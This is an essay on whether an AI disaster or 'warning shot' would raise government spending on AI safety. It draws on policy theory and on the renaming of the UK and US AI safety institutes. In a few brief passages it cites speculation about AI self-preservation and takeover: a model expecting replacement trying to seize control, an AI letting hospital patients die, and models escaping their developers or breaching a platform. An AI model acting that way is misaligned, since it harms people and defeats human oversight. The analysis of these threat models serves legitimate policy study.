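People who worry about advanced AI call their version of a focusing event a "warning shot", meaning an incident that does real but survivable harm and so alerts governments to a greater danger. The research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) include what might serve as a warning shot and how one could lead to useful change.

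The hopeful case is that an AI incident will give warning before a catastrophe, and that governments will respond by spending more on safety. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls that early writers on AI safety expected little or no warning, because an AI system capable of rebelling would also be capable of winning. The post gives several reasons to doubt this. Companies often retrain and replace their models, so a model that expected replacement might try to take control before it was ready. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might overestimate its abilities and fail in public. Governments find it hard to justify acting against a danger that nobody has seen, but after an incident they would be responding to a demonstrated failure, which they do all the time.

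The usual reply is that Covid-19 killed millions and governments still underfund preparation for the next pandemic. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer lc (2022) argues in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* that this is the wrong comparison, because most people see a pandemic as a natural event with nobody to punish, while an AI disaster would have a large and already unpopular company behind it. lc thinks Three Mile Island and the attacks of 11 September 2001 are better precedents. Regulation after Three Mile Island made new American reactors uneconomic, and the intelligence agencies' budgets grew enormously after the attacks.

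The point about blame is a good one, and the *Exxon Valdez* supports it. Three Mile Island is a weaker precedent. Orders for new American reactors had already slumped before the accident, so it doesn't fully explain the industry's decline. And if regulation caused the decline, the accident is an example of a shock leading to restrictions rather than public spending. A commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* observes that rules limiting an industry's growth are easier to pass than new spending because their cost is less obvious. So after an AI disaster, a government could impose strict rules on companies but leave its own testing institute's budget much the same.

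Doubters mostly expect a shock to cause confusion. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, imagines an AI system that decides to let several thousand intensive-care patients die. News comes from one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has moved on, and some of those still listening start debating end-of-life care. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, concludes that an incident works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean and what to do next. She recommends years of public persuasion beforehand.

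*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, adds that any survivable disaster would probably come from an AI too weak to threaten everyone, because one clever enough to do so would not make a clumsy attempt first. Companies could then argue that the solution is a smarter model.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post from 2026, turns such doubts into a checklist of eight conditions. An effective warning shot has to be likely, early enough to act on, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI, it has to make them hostile to further AI development, and a suitable policy has to be ready. The post gives no probabilities, but if each condition had an 80 per cent chance and all were independent, they would all hold only about 17 per cent of the time (0.8⁸). The true figure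 could be a good deal higher because the conditions are linked, as a visceral event is more likely to be sudden. The post also finds serious weaknesses in most of its candidate warning shots. For example, investigators might never learn whether AI had helped to create a pandemic virus, and generals impressed by AI weapons would want more of them.

Most of these writers ask whether a disaster would make governments halt or sharply restrict AI development. A budget increase is a much smaller request. It imposes no direct cost on the companies and doesn't require hostility to AI, since a minister who wants the industry to flourish may fund testing to reassure the public. The doubters' objections about hostility and superintelligence therefore matter less here than their objections about attribution and readiness.

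But the money spent after a shock may not go to AI safety. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts that after an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or water supply, most of the effort would go into using AI for defence. That could cost billions without adding to AI safety spending, which excludes general cyber defence. Another commenter on lc's post compares the likely result to the War on Cancer, with grants awarded by criteria that make sense to Congress but not necessarily to the people who worry most about AI.

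### Counting the events that led nowhere

The famous cases give a misleading idea of how often shocks produce money. In an invented example, a country has 200 serious disasters over twenty years. Five of them lead to a programme's budget tripling, and three other programmes' budgets triple for unrelated reasons. Disasters are then behind five of the eight increases, or 63 per cent, but only 2.5 per cent of disasters lead to an increase. Histories of policy usually start from the increases, but someone waiting for an AI incident to raise a budget needs to know how often incidents have that effect.

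In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared the floods, storms and other natural hazards of 2007 to 2011 in 85 countries with changes in each country's disaster policy by 2011 to 2015. They measured hazards by the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses, each relative to what was normal for that country. They measured policy using governments' own ratings, from 1 to 5, of their progress in 22 activities such as early warning.

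Countries that had suffered unusually severe disasters did not improve the most, as they should have if disasters drove reform. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, and controlling for income, starting scores and type of hazard did not change this. Chile and Japan, both rich, had similarly severe disasters relative to their histories, yet Chile's policy score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly changed.

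This weakens any claim that a bad enough disaster reliably brings reform, but it does less to weaken the claim that shocks cause the rare leap. An average over 85 countries can be close to zero even if two or three of them changed dramatically, and a five-point scale can't show that a budget tripled. Governments also scored themselves. Floods and storms are familiar, and most countries already had policies for them. The first AI disaster to kill many people would be new, and lc's point about having a company to blame would apply.

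Evidence on budgets supports the shock view somewhat better. In Denmark, Germany, Britain and the United States from 1964 to 1999, shifts in political attention coincided with both increases and cuts in spending. Attention seems to make a budget more likely to change without determining whether it rises or falls. Cavalieri's European figures fit this pattern, since the debt crisis drove large cuts. Similarly, an AI incident at a government testing institute might lead legislators to ask why they were funding the institute at all.

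### Attention and the budget calendar

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which an event causes "alarmed discovery" of a problem, people demand a solution, and then they learn what it would cost and lose interest. DeLeo and colleagues likewise say the opportunity for policy change is the fairly short period when the public and the media are focused on a disaster and the recovery from it. The regular American budget process is so slow that, unless Congress passes a supplemental appropriation, it will probably vote on the response after the disaster has left the news.

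The delay hurts prevention most. The best time to build stronger houses is during rebuilding, but Birkland found that people are least interested then because they want their homes back. Only experts are left to keep the subject on the agenda.

Shocks don't always lead to more funding. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency started Project Impact, which helped towns and businesses prepare for disasters together. Seattle took part, and when an earthquake struck the region in 2001, supporters credited the project with limiting the damage. The Bush administration ended it that year, calling it ineffective, and members of Congress tried and failed to restore $25 million. Birkland points out that the project was too new to have firm evidence behind it, that Congress had never required it by law, and that it had few local champions. A disaster that does little damage also makes a poor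 focusing event, so a prevention programme that works can remove the best argument for funding it.

Public attention doesn't have to last as long after a disaster if much of the legislative work is already done. Congress passed a law seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and that was probably soon enough because long negotiations had already produced much of what it needed. Existing programmes have a similar advantage, because legislators can fund them without designing anything. DeLeo and colleagues complain that much legislation after disasters funds existing programmes without checking whether they work. This may be poor policymaking, but it favours a country that already has an AI testing institute when an incident happens.

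### What an event shows

A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same event can look like a warning to one person and a minor, easily patched bug to another. People disagreed in this way about Three Mile Island, which one side saw as a near-catastrophe and the other as safety systems doing their job.

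Covid-19 is an even clearer case. Some biosecurity experts had long wanted to stop experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and nobody could rule out that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of this should have been enough reason to ban the riskiest work. But as of August 2025 such research continued largely unrestricted worldwide, and they suspect that the political fight over the virus's origin made a ban harder.

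Flight 800 shows that governments sometimes spend money after a shock even when its meaning is disputed. A plausible early explanation from people in authority may be enough. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) applies this to AI. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The essay suggests that this drew letters from Congress and state attorneys general, when so many earlier incidents had not, partly because the companies themselves stressed how serious it was. That is a plausible guess from a handful of cases, but the earlier incidents may instead have prepared officials to take the next one seriously.

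Research on natural disasters gives this second explanation some support. DeLeo and colleagues cite work on flooding which found that policy windows tend to open as experience with the same problem accumulates, sometimes including the experience of neighbouring places, rather than after a single event. The last event before the decision then gets the credit, even if it was no worse than the earlier ones.

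## The view that pressure builds until institutions give way

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, prefer to explain large policy changes by accumulated pressure. Signs of a problem arrive all the time, but officials respond to most of them too weakly, so the gap between the problem and the policy widens until the government makes a large correction. If the last event before a budget jump gets the credit for pressure that earlier events built up, the real cause may be years older than it looks.

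German citizenship law followed this pattern. A 1913 law based citizenship on descent and stayed in force for almost 87 years, while millions of foreign workers settled in the country and had children there. *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, 2018) describes new naturalisation rules in 1977 and shorter residency requirements in 1990 as small adjustments. Then in 1999 parliament opened citizenship to children born and raised in Germany, whatever their parents' descent.

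### Limited attention

Governments rarely lack information about a problem. Lobbyists, think tanks and agencies all have reasons to supply it, and Congress pays several agencies to produce more. Attention is much scarcer. Committees and departments can handle many routine matters at once, but a big change usually needs the attention of leaders, who can concentrate on only a few things at a time.

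Jones and Baumgartner give the example of Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. Policymakers had plenty of information that something was wrong there but treated it as irrelevant until the photographs came out.

The way officials combine information also affects how suddenly budgets change. In a simulation, Jones and Baumgartner added up five erratic indicators of a problem. With equal weights, the ups and downs mostly cancelled out, and the total had a kurtosis of 2.94, close to the normal curve's 3. When they gave one indicator 80 per cent of the weight and the others 5 per cent each, kurtosis rose to 5.65. People who rely on one indicator do well until something they weren't watching turns out to matter, and then they have to catch up. A minister who judged AI policy mainly by investment figures, for example, might not notice a growing backlog of untested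 models.

### Institutional friction

Officials who have noticed a problem still need other people's agreement, and institutional friction makes that agreement hard to get. Jones and Baumgartner argue that resistance depends on the size of the proposal and the strength of the case for it. Opponents seldom fight a trivial increase. They do fight bigger ones, and a system with many votes and vetoes gives them many chances to do so. But when the case becomes overwhelming, resistance can collapse, and people who had stayed out of the argument may join the winning side and push for more than the problem warrants. This would explain why moderate budget changes are so rare.

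Friction also slows cuts. Once a government takes a problem seriously, it may create an agency with its own staff and long-term commitments, which make spending hard to reduce when the problem eases. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, therefore expect governments to be slow both to take up new problems and to drop old ones.

### A small threshold model

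Suppose the need for spending on some problem grows by one unit a year. The government leaves spending unchanged until it is ten units below the need, then closes the whole gap. Each decade, spending stays flat for nine years and jumps by ten units in the tenth. Over a century it rises by 100 units, the same as if the government had added one unit every year.

| Threshold | Years between jumps | Size of each jump | Jumps per century | Kurtosis of yearly changes |
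|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 18.1 |

Raising the threshold makes jumps rarer and larger without changing how much the government spends in the long run.

If an accident raises the need by two extra units in year eight, the gap goes from seven units to ten, and spending jumps by ten that year. If the same accident happens in year three, the gap goes from two units to five and the government does nothing that year, but the jump still comes in year eight instead of year ten. The accident brings the jump forward by two years in both cases, but almost everyone would call it the cause only in the first.

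Advocates who win a modest budget rise every year may be postponing a large one. If a government meets 30 per cent of each year's new need, the gap widens by only 0.7 units a year, so the jump does not come until year 15.

In Jones and Baumgartner's simulation, pressure can fade as well as build, because they draw each period's signal at random from a normal curve and it can be negative. Below the threshold, the government responds to only part of the signal, and the rest carries over. Over a million periods, the distribution of responses had a sharp central peak and fat tails. The pattern disappeared when they removed this friction.

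Unlike the small model, their published formula doesn't clear the backlog all at once when the threshold is crossed. It restores a full response to the current signal. Jones, Zalányi and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Threshold Modeling of Budget Changes*, found that raising the threshold in a model of this type makes big changes rarer but not larger, because their size still depends on the current signal. So the prediction that long neglect leads to a bigger jump depends on governments eventually making up for what they have neglected, and they might instead make only a modest change.

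### Earthquakes and sandpiles

Researchers often compare this process to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust in place while forces below keep pushing, and strain builds until the plates slip. Baumgartner and colleagues emphasize that a violent earthquake comes from this stored strain and doesn't require a stronger push just beforehand.

The physicist Per Bak made a similar point with sand. When grains fall onto a pile one at a time, most cause a tiny slide or none at all. Occasionally one sets off an avalanche, although it is no heavier than the grains before it. This is an attractive picture of politics because it allows an ordinary event to set off an extraordinary change.

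But the sandpile comparison is misleading in several ways. In *Are Political Systems Poised between the "Order" of Friction and the "Chaos" of Urgency?*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2006) point out that many sandpiles have friction but only very special ones behave like this. They see no theoretical reason why politics should resemble one of those.

Sand also stays on the pile until it slides, while political pressure can fade without any government response. A company may fix the flaw that alarmed people, or the public may lose interest.

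The pressure needed to change a budget also depends on what else is on the agenda. Baumgartner and colleagues observe that a war or an economic crisis makes it harder to get other issues onto the agenda, while attention to one problem can make it easier to raise a related one, as the "war on terror" did in the United States. An AI incident might therefore lead to a large budget increase in a quiet year but none during a banking crisis.

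The sandpile differs from the small threshold model most importantly in how an avalanche grows. In Bak's model, a spot that becomes too steep drops grains on its neighbours, and some of those topple in turn. The size of the avalanche depends on this chain reaction, so you can predict little about the next slide from the amount of sand on the pile. The small threshold model contains only one programme and its backlog, with no neighbours to set off. Anyone who uses the sandpile to argue that pressure builds up also assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that movement spreads.

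### Evidence from three countries

If friction causes jumps, decisions that need more people's agreement should be more punctuated. Baumgartner and colleagues tested this with 32 sets of records from the United States, Denmark and Belgium, which they sorted into inputs (such as elections and news coverage), policy processes (such as parliamentary questions, bills and laws) and budgets. They reason that because institutions in the same country face the same outside events, differences in how punctuated their decisions are must come from the institutions themselves.

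The table gives the average L-kurtosis at each stage, calculated from the study's individual scores. The Danish input figure covers elections only. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of 0.123.

| Country | Inputs | Policy processes | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Belgium | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that changes become more punctuated as decisions move through government. Budgets are far more punctuated than anything else they scored. The earlier increase, from news coverage to laws, is weaker. In the United States it appears in ordinary kurtosis but not in L-kurtosis, which the researchers consider more accurate. American laws have to get through two chambers, while a newspaper editor can change the subject overnight. Yet the laws have an L-kurtosis of 0.25, compared with 0.28 for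 *New York Times* stories.

Comparisons between countries don't settle the matter either. An American president can issue an executive order alone, while in Belgium the whole cabinet has to adopt one. Belgian orders are more punctuated (0.32 against 0.25), as the friction account predicts. But Belgian laws are also more punctuated, even though the researchers expected laws to be harder to pass in the United States. The Belgian records cover only ten yearly changes, so neither result deserves much weight.

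Some of the difference between budgets and the other records probably also comes from how far each can rise, which has little to do with friction. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues note in their 2006 paper that Congress can hold only so many hearings, which limits how much attention a subject can get. A small programme's budget has no such ceiling and can go up tenfold.

### Contagion

The main rival explanation is contagion, in which decision-makers copy one another. Officials can't study every problem themselves, so when a colleague suddenly takes one seriously, they may assume there is a good reason. Each official who follows makes others more likely to do the same. Contagion can also prevent change, because everyone else's inaction looks like evidence that nothing is wrong.

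The two explanations differ on whether the government must have been neglecting the problem before a jump. Friction requires that it was, whereas contagion can cause a jump even if the government was handling the problem well, because one politician's alarm can spread quickly to others.

Jones and Baumgartner accept that friction alone can't explain how budgets change. Their simulated budgets had fewer extreme changes than real ones, and in 2006 Jones and colleagues found that friction produced a double exponential distribution instead of the power function that real budgets follow. They suspect that the missing extreme changes occur because "urgency is contagious", but say they can't confirm this directly.

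Walgrave and Vliegenthart (2010), in *Why are policy agendas punctuated?*, tried to separate friction from contagion in Belgium in the 1990s. They sorted 10,555 parliamentary questions from 12 parties and about 180,000 news items from nine outlets into 25 subjects. For each party and subject, they estimated how much of the change in attention followed from the party's own past behaviour, including the time since its last big surge, and how much followed earlier moves by other parties. They treated the first part as friction and the second as contagion. Then they removed each part and measured how punctuated the remainder was. They did the same for the news outlets.

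In parliament, removing friction cut the average L-kurtosis from 0.757 to 0.450. Removing contagion cut it only to 0.636, and removing both cut it to 0.446, barely lower than removing friction alone. Contagion mattered somewhat more in the media, where removing friction cut the average from 0.606 to 0.463 and removing both cut it to 0.443. All these figures are still far above that of a normal curve, so much of the pattern remains unexplained.

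The method has weaknesses that Walgrave and Vliegenthart partly admit. A party that raises a subject a week after its rival may be copying, or may have heard the same news later. A party's own history is an imprecise measure of friction, since it doesn't show whether anyone was blocking anything.

The study also measures attention, which is easy to change. Walgrave and Vliegenthart expect copying where people can act alone, watch each other and move easily, and friction where they need each other's consent. Almost every change in a country's budget process needs others' consent, so copying should be weaker there than in the news. It could be strong between countries, because no government needs another's permission to spend. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in the same month, which is consistent with copying, but also with two governments reacting separately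 to the same worries.

### When the trigger is interchangeable

If built-up pressure is the main cause of budget jumps, it matters little which event triggers one. In the small model, once the gap reaches nine units, any event that adds one more will trigger a jump, and so will an uneventful year. A forecaster would learn more from measuring the gap than from guessing whether the next AI incident will involve a hospital or a power grid.

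Some evidence supports this view. Baumgartner and colleagues cite earlier work on French government spending since 1820, which found that small changes broken by sudden jumps remained nearly as pronounced when wars and foreign occupation were left out. Wars and occupation therefore can't account for most of the pattern, though smaller shocks might. They also cite a study of the Queen's Speech, in which British governments announced their plans for the coming year. Only six of the 27 largest shifts in priorities came in a new government's first year. A change of government therefore isn't the usual trigger, but such years are uncommon, so elections could still make a shift more likely.

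Neglect may also cause the disasters that trigger new spending. *Political Institutions, Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and Policy Disasters* (2021) argues that governments which let more errors accumulate will suffer more avoidable disasters, and that poor information flow will contribute more to this than the number of people with a veto. If that is right, a disaster and the spending that follows it can both result from the same accumulated errors, and a study that looked only at the disaster would overstate its effect on spending.

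Even if many different events could trigger a jump in spending, the event still has to concern AI safety, since pressure for general cyber defence may do nothing for AI safety budgets. The trigger would also matter more if policymakers follow one another, because a warning from a finance minister is more likely to make others rush to act than the same warning from a backbencher.

### Can the account be wrong?

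The main objection is that researchers rarely measure unmet demand independently of the budget changes it is supposed to explain. They can infer from a jump that pressure had passed the threshold, and from a flat budget that it hadn't. The account therefore fits either outcome equally well without explaining it, and letting the threshold move makes it even easier to fit.

Jones, Zalányi and colleagues found that a model with one threshold produced too few extreme budget changes, so they used three thresholds and three levels of partial response. They searched for the six values that best matched each country's budget. The best fit for the United States put the middle threshold at 0 and the top one at 3, while for France they were 1.6 and 4.6. Six adjustable values give the model a lot of freedom to fit fewer than 200 yearly changes in French spending, and nobody had measured any of the six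 in an actual government. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe the information officials receive and have to reconstruct the process from its results.

The three-country study avoids part of this problem by comparing institutions that face the same events. But its inputs are votes and news stories, and a swing between two parties is a poor measure of how badly any particular programme needs money. Desmarais's objection to inferring too much from the shape of budget changes also applies here. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* urges researchers to start measuring the inputs.

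Pressure can also last for years without a jump. In *The Evolution of the Theoretical Foundations of Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, Givel (2010) cites research that found no sudden jumps in Pacific Northwest forest policy, state tobacco policy or federal fuel-efficiency rules. A defender could reply that the threshold in these cases was very high, but the same could be said of any case in which pressure produced no jump.

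A fair test would define demand in advance, using a measure other than money. For an AI testing institute, this could be the share of important new models it had to leave untested, or the number of dangerous abilities for which it had no reliable test. Researchers could then check whether, after similar events, budgets jump more often for programmes with large gaps than for those with small ones. They could also compare Britain with the United States. If need grows equally fast in both countries, friction implies that Britain would adjust its institute's budget more often and in smaller steps.

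Nobody seems to have such a measure for AI safety. Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed, and this account depends on that number.

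## The view that framing and the choice of who decides matter most

A government could measure unmet need exactly and still not know what to buy. Officials could treat a backlog of untested AI models as a consumer-safety problem, a gap in national defence or an obstacle to exports, and in each case they would turn to a different department with a different budget.

The central argument of Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) is that policy and its funding shift sharply when an issue's policy image changes and a new venue takes over the issue. A policy image is the shared understanding of what a problem is about, part fact and part emotional appeal. A venue is the committee, department or office with the authority to decide.

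### How image and venue work together

Small groups of specialists handle most issues most of the time. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call such a group a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it and a simple, appealing image protects it. Outsiders leave the group alone because the subject looks technical and the results look good.

Then critics draw attention to another side of the subject. When the debate shifts from reactor design to evacuating a town, for example, it involves mayors, judges and the local newspaper as well as engineers. The newcomers hold hearings, and the news coverage draws in more people, most of whom want change. They rewrite the rules and set up new bodies, which stay in place after the public loses interest.

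In the friction account, America's many committees and courts mostly obstruct change. Baumgartner and colleagues agree that they usually do, but add that a campaign blocked in one venue can try another, such as a state legislature when Congress refuses. Once change is under way, overlapping responsibilities also let many officials join in at once.

### Nuclear power and crime

Civilian nuclear power is Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book, describes an American public convinced in 1955 that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Two decades and billions of dollars later, Americans were just as sure that it was dangerous and "somehow devious".

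At first, very few people had a say in US nuclear policy. From 1946 to 1977 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had exclusive jurisdiction over every bill on civilian or military nuclear power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. Its counterpart in the executive branch, the Atomic Energy Commission, promoted reactors and also regulated them. While people associated nuclear power with progress and expertise, few politicians outside this circle had reason to object. As opponents publicised the dangers, others claimed a role. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

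Both changes came before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and so did much of the shift in opinion, if "two decades" is about right. The industry had already lost its protected position by the time of the accident. This order of events favours the framing view over the shock view, but it can't rule out a more ordinary cause, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly in the same years.

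The nuclear case is mostly about an industry losing favour, so it is weak evidence about how a programme gains money. Crime is a better example. Before the late 1960s the federal government did little about it. Then press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all increased while there were riots in American cities. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. That growth, about 26 per cent a year, is fast for a government programme but much slower than tripling in two years. Baumgartner and colleagues can't say which of the three trends was the main cause, because each reinforced the others.

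The framing view has one advantage over the pressure account because researchers can measure an issue's image before its budget changes. Baumgartner and Jones tracked magazine and newspaper coverage, congressional records and interest groups over several decades for eight issues, from pesticides to child abuse. They also collected data on how serious the underlying problems were, which they call "reality checks". Eight issues is a small sample, though, and two scholars of instability were likely to choose the issues that had reversed most sharply.

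Baumgartner and Jones's distinction between a "wave of enthusiasm" and a "wave of criticism" matters for AI, which is going through both at once. Enthusiasm for a new technology helps its promoters win money and institutions that favor them. Criticism threatens those arrangements, but it may lead to regulation instead of spending.

Agreeing that something is bad doesn't settle what to do about it. Nobody in politics defends drug abuse or child abuse, yet Baumgartner and Jones point out that the possible policies range from education and treatment to criminal punishment.

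### Securitisation

Scholars of international relations have a narrower theory about one image, that of an issue as a matter of survival. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that people turn an issue into a security issue by presenting it this way, a process they called securitisation. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists the five sectors where they thought this could happen: military, environmental, economic, societal and political.

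A speaker, usually someone in authority, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state or the economy. This is only an attempt until the audience accepts the claim. Once it does, the speaker can more easily call for what Buzan and Wæver later termed "urgent and exceptional measures", in a definition quoted by Stritzel (2007).

In a budget, an exceptional measure might be a supplemental appropriation, an exception to a stopgap law or a draw on the British Treasury's reserve. Securitisation could therefore help a small programme avoid having its funding based on last year's amount. But the theory doesn't predict how much money will follow, and it can be hard to tell whose agreement counts. Voters might accept that AI threatens their survival while the subcommittee that funds CAISI does not. Wæver himself was wary of securitisation, because treating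 something as an emergency lets officials avoid ordinary debate.

Framing a problem as a threat to the nation also tends to change who decides what to do about it. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies then have a strong claim to it, and they have far more money than a measurement agency.

### New names for the two institutes

Britain was the first to drop the word "safety". On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes a new criminal misuse team at the institute, which would work with the Home Office to study problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The government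 said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The remit largely supports both claims. Ten days later, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government warned that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Loss of control, the danger that most worries many AI safety researchers, remained in the remit after the change of name.

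The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He still kept the national security tests, with a focus on "demonstrable risks". CAISI would also serve as industry's main contact in government, assess international AI competition and help secure American dominance of AI standards.

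The word "demonstrable" probably disadvantaged work on loss of control, because in mid-2025 a tester could show a model helping with a cyberattack much more easily than a model escaping its developers. The incidents of 2026 made loss of control easier to demonstrate.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described a continuation of the institute's core mission with bipartisan support. Both have a point, because the government kept many of the tests but changed its reasons for running them. Those reasons could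 matter a good deal when someone has to choose between more tests and more help for industry.

CAISI's latest name came from President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes that the legal definition stayed the same. The bill to put CAISI into law, drafted three months earlier, used another name, the "Center for AI Security and Innovation" (House Science Committee, 2026). The president and the bill's supporters presented different images of the same small centre.

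### New people in charge

Where decisions are made may matter more than the names. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). The co-leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

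Senators have adjusted by writing to Clayton and the president's science adviser. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, who chairs an Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked them for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* identifies Clayton as chair of the task force.

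CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press (via ABC News). Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. CAISI had already stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director.

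Britain has also moved its AI Security Institute (AISI) closer to the centre of government. AISI developed under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but its official page now places it in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. In August 2026, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* reported on a separate taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The following month, the government made Jade Leung both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to that taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In late November, the institute wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham.

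A prime minister who cares about AISI can press the Treasury harder than a science minister can, and can also ask for more in return. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

If Baumgartner and Jones are right, both institutes are now more likely to get a sudden budget increase than they were in 2025. CAISI's funding had not risen by November 2026, but the task force was only a month old then, so it is too early to count the lack of an increase as a failure of the theory.

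### DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment"

The image of AI as a race was tested earlier, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The model came close to the best American reasoning models, apparently at a much lower cost. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 preceded a surge in American spending on science. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

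No comparable surge of public money followed. Private companies were to fund Stargate, the plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres that people often mention alongside DeepSeek, and Trump had announced it on 21 January, before the market panic. Congress then funded the rest of fiscal 2025 with a full-year stopgap, which is a very poor way to fund a new programme.

The tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025 included $150 million for the Department of Energy's work on scientific data and AI models, and $250 million for AI at the military's Cyber Command. Congress might well have provided both sums without DeepSeek, and neither was for AI safety. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which brings together 15 federal agencies to use AI for science. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents it under the slogan "America is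 in a race".

The rivalry image more clearly affected what the government tested. A "Sputnik moment" can give a testing institute new work without much new money. CAISI's June 2025 remit included looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, and that autumn it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

One failed comparison doesn't refute the framing view, and in some ways it supports it. Baumgartner and Jones's theory requires both an image that catches on and a new venue that takes over the issue. In this case, the image caught on immediately among investors and journalists, but no new venue with its own budget took over.

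### What wording does to public opinion

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of an image by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in 2018 as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults, which they reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). One group read a nationalist message, another read about the risks of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read none of these. Only the arms race message clearly changed people's views, lowering support for investing more in military AI.

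*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Respondents still worried much more about the immediate harms.

These results are mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to argue for AI safety spending by pointing to AI's dangers, and they give little evidence that talk of rivalry automatically raises support for military AI. But neither study asked people to choose between budgets, and opinions that shift right after someone reads a headline may shift back after the next one. The 2018 experiment also took place before most people had used a chatbot.

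The public is only one of the audiences that matter, and few voters have heard of CAISI. A subcommittee chair who came to see CAISI as part of national defence could do more for its budget than a gain of a few points in a national poll. However, researchers can't easily use randomised experiments to test how framing affects subcommittee chairs.

### Could the money go to the wrong thing?

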